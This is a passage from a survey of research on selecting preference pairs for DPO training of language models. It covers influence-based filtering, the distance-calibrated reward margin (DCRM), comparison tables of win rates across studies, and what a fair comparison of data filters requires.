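A positive value means that a small training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss. The value depends on the model's current parameters, so the same pair can have a positive value for one model and a negative one for another.

One experiment ran DPO on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After every pass, the pairs were split into thirds by influence, and training continued on each third separately. On the lowest third, the training loss fell but the test loss rose, and the average test margin dropped below zero. On the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the average test margin kept growing. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both the test loss and the average test margin.

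A few extreme pairs can produce the seemingly contradictory pattern in the highest third. If one test pair has a margin of 10 and nine have margins of −0.2, the average margin is 0.82, but the average loss is 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score.

Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues use two faster measures. One is the implicit margin after a short period of DPO. The other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They keep pairs in the middle range on both measures. On Llama 3.2 1B, the implicit margin correlated with influence at 0.67, so dropping both ends of the margin ranking removes many pairs with extreme influence.

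The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts after DPO on UltraFeedback. Each model is compared with the same model before DPO, so 50% would mean no improvement. The random subset and the three filters below it in the table, except alignment potential, kept 64% of the pairs.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random subset | 75.9% | 64.1% |
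| Filtered by GPT-4 ratings | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Filtered by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Filtered by alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Middle range on both measures | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs outside the middle range | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The GPT-4 filter helped Llama but made no difference for Qwen. Alignment potential worked better than the reward model filter for Qwen but worse for Llama. These results fit the view that a pair's value depends on the model, though differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

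In the last row, training only on the discarded pairs still improved both models on this test, which would be surprising if most of those labels were wrong. However, Qwen fell below 50% on another, smaller test. The discarded set is also smaller than the others, and training on a random 36% of the data would show how much of the deficit comes from size.

Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs selected for two models overlap more when the models are from the same family, but Gao and colleagues found that models learn pairs in a fairly consistent order. Both results can be true if the same pairs tend to be harder for every model but some models benefit from harder pairs than others do, as Gao and colleagues' results with three sizes of Qwen suggest.

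### Irrelevant differences between responses

Two pairs with the same margin can also differ in how much else separates the responses. If a correct answer has a different tone, layout and length from the incorrect one, the model may learn any of these instead of correctness. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure the margin relative to the total difference:

DCRM = [σ(reward margin) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1).

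The name stands for "distance-calibrated reward margin". Here e is the number of word pieces that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The ArmoRM margins in their datasets average between 0.01 and 0.04, and for numbers this small the numerator is about a quarter of the margin. Halving the distance between two responses therefore raises the score about as much as doubling the margin.

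They tested this on UltraFeedback prompts with three ways of building pairs. In "same source" pairs, one model writes five responses and ArmoRM picks the best and worst. In "two sources" pairs, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each write one response and ArmoRM picks the winner. "Fixed" pairs contain the same two responses as "two sources" pairs, but Gemma's always counts as chosen because it is the stronger model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

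| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Same source: the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Same source: Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Same source: Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Two sources | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Fixed | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Training on the fixed pairs left Llama 3.2 worse than before. Huang and Goyal found consistent stylistic differences between the two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's responses, and the trained model learned them. Based on ArmoRM's scores, the fixed labels were also wrong more often, since Gemma's response scored higher in only about 70% of pairs.

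Across many datasets of this kind, DCRM correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, while the margin alone correlated at 0.43. The two distances correlated at −0.51 and −0.55, so in these experiments the similarity of the responses predicted the improvement slightly better than the margin did.

Huang and Goyal then chose new pairs from the same pool of responses to maximise DCRM. With Llama 3.2's own responses, this reduced the average margin from 0.042 to 0.036 but raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. With Mistral's responses, the margin also shrank and the win rate rose from 19.4% to 21.7%. The gains are modest and come from single runs, but they show that pairs with a narrower margin can work as well or better when the responses differ less in other ways. Llama 2 gained nothing from new pairs of its own responses, perhaps because those responses were already similar.

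Selecting pairs by similarity alone is not enough. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward from the score and picked the most similar responses, Llama 2 reached 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full score. Using a margin filter to discard near-identical ties is therefore right, but the margin doesn't distinguish pairs that differ in one important detail from pairs that differ in everything.

They also had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in 200 pairs from each dataset. Only 36% to 45% of these differences were both relevant, such as in helpfulness or truthfulness, and in favour of the chosen response. If that is typical, most of the prominent differences in a preference pair are distractions even when the label is right. This could be another reason why easy pairs work better when labels are clean, since a larger relevant difference is harder to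 mistake for an irrelevant one.

Selecting pairs with similar responses could increase likelihood displacement in DPO. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues linked displacement to similar internal representations, not to the number of edits, so pairs with a high DCRM aren't necessarily the ones that cause it.

### The studies side by side

The main studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| Study | Measure | Sign | Pairs kept | Compared with | Judge or test |
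|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model margin, or implicit margin for DPO | Absolute | Widest 40–90% | All pairs, random subsets of equal size | GPT-4 on HH-RLHF |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins combined | Signed | Highest 10% | All pairs, random 10% | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin | Signed | Lowest 10% | All pairs, random 10% | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
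| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Signed | Lowest-loss 50% | All pairs | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap | Never negative | All, with the closest 12% used for SFT | DPO on all pairs | GPT-4.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle reward gap | Never negative | Widest 20% | All pairs, harder pairs | – |
| Huang and colleagues | External minus implicit margin | Absolute | Highest 40% | Random 40% | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
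| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit margin and loss difference | Signed | Middle 52–64% | All pairs, random subsets of equal size | Language model judge, against the model before DPO |
| Wu and colleagues | Implicit margin | Signed | 80% of each batch, mostly near the average | All pairs | GPT-4 on HH-RLHF |
| Huang and Goyal | Margin relative to distance | Signed | Best pair for each prompt | Usual pairs for each prompt | GPT-4o mini on three chat tests |

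Several of the apparent contradictions arise because the experiments tested different things. Pang and colleagues, for example, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that wider gaps gave higher win rates. This result helps a developer who can use only one group, but it doesn't show whether close pairs do harm in the full dataset. Qi and colleagues also compared small subsets, but theirs included contradicted pairs.

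The answer also depends on what is tested. Qi and colleagues' Skywork selection, for example, helped with difficult chat comparisons but not with reasoning. Pang and colleagues cite another study in which removing difficult pairs harmed DPO on tests of trustworthiness. A filter that raises the win rate in general chat may therefore be a poor choice for a model meant for other uses.

### What a fair test needs

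A fair test would compare every filtered dataset with several random subsets of the same size. Without them, the effect of using fewer pairs or training for fewer steps can be mistaken for an effect of the filter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, deleting 36% of the pairs at random lowered Llama's win rate by 2.5 points, while one of their smaller models gained three points when trained on a random 56% of the data. Several random subsets would show how large such changes usually are. To measure the effect of near ties, researchers would also have to remove near ties and contradicted pairs in separate runs.

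Every dataset also needs its own β, learning rate and number of training passes. Researchers should try the same number of settings for the full data, the random subsets and the filtered data, and choose among them using prompts that aren't in the final test. Otherwise filtering can appear better because they tuned it more carefully, or worse because they reused settings that suit the full dataset.

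We can't tell from a better win rate whether a filter removed label noise or useful hard examples. To find out, several people would have to relabel a random sample of the discarded pairs and rate how strong each preference is. A sample of 200 would be enough for a rough estimate, with a standard error of about three percentage points if 30% of the discarded pairs were mislabelled. Relabelling a sample of the kept pairs as well would show whether the discarded ones were mislabelled more often.

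The final requirement is a test set of close comparisons, because the main harm from filtering may be a loss of fine judgment, which ordinary benchmarks barely measure. Single votes are a weak basis for such a test. On pairs with a true margin of 0.2, a reward model that always picks the better response would match only 55% of votes, while random guessing would match 50%. That difference is two standard errors with 400 votes and four with 1,600. A test built from questions with checkable answers, where the wrong response contains one small mistake, would need far fewer pairs, but it would measure correctness rather than taste.
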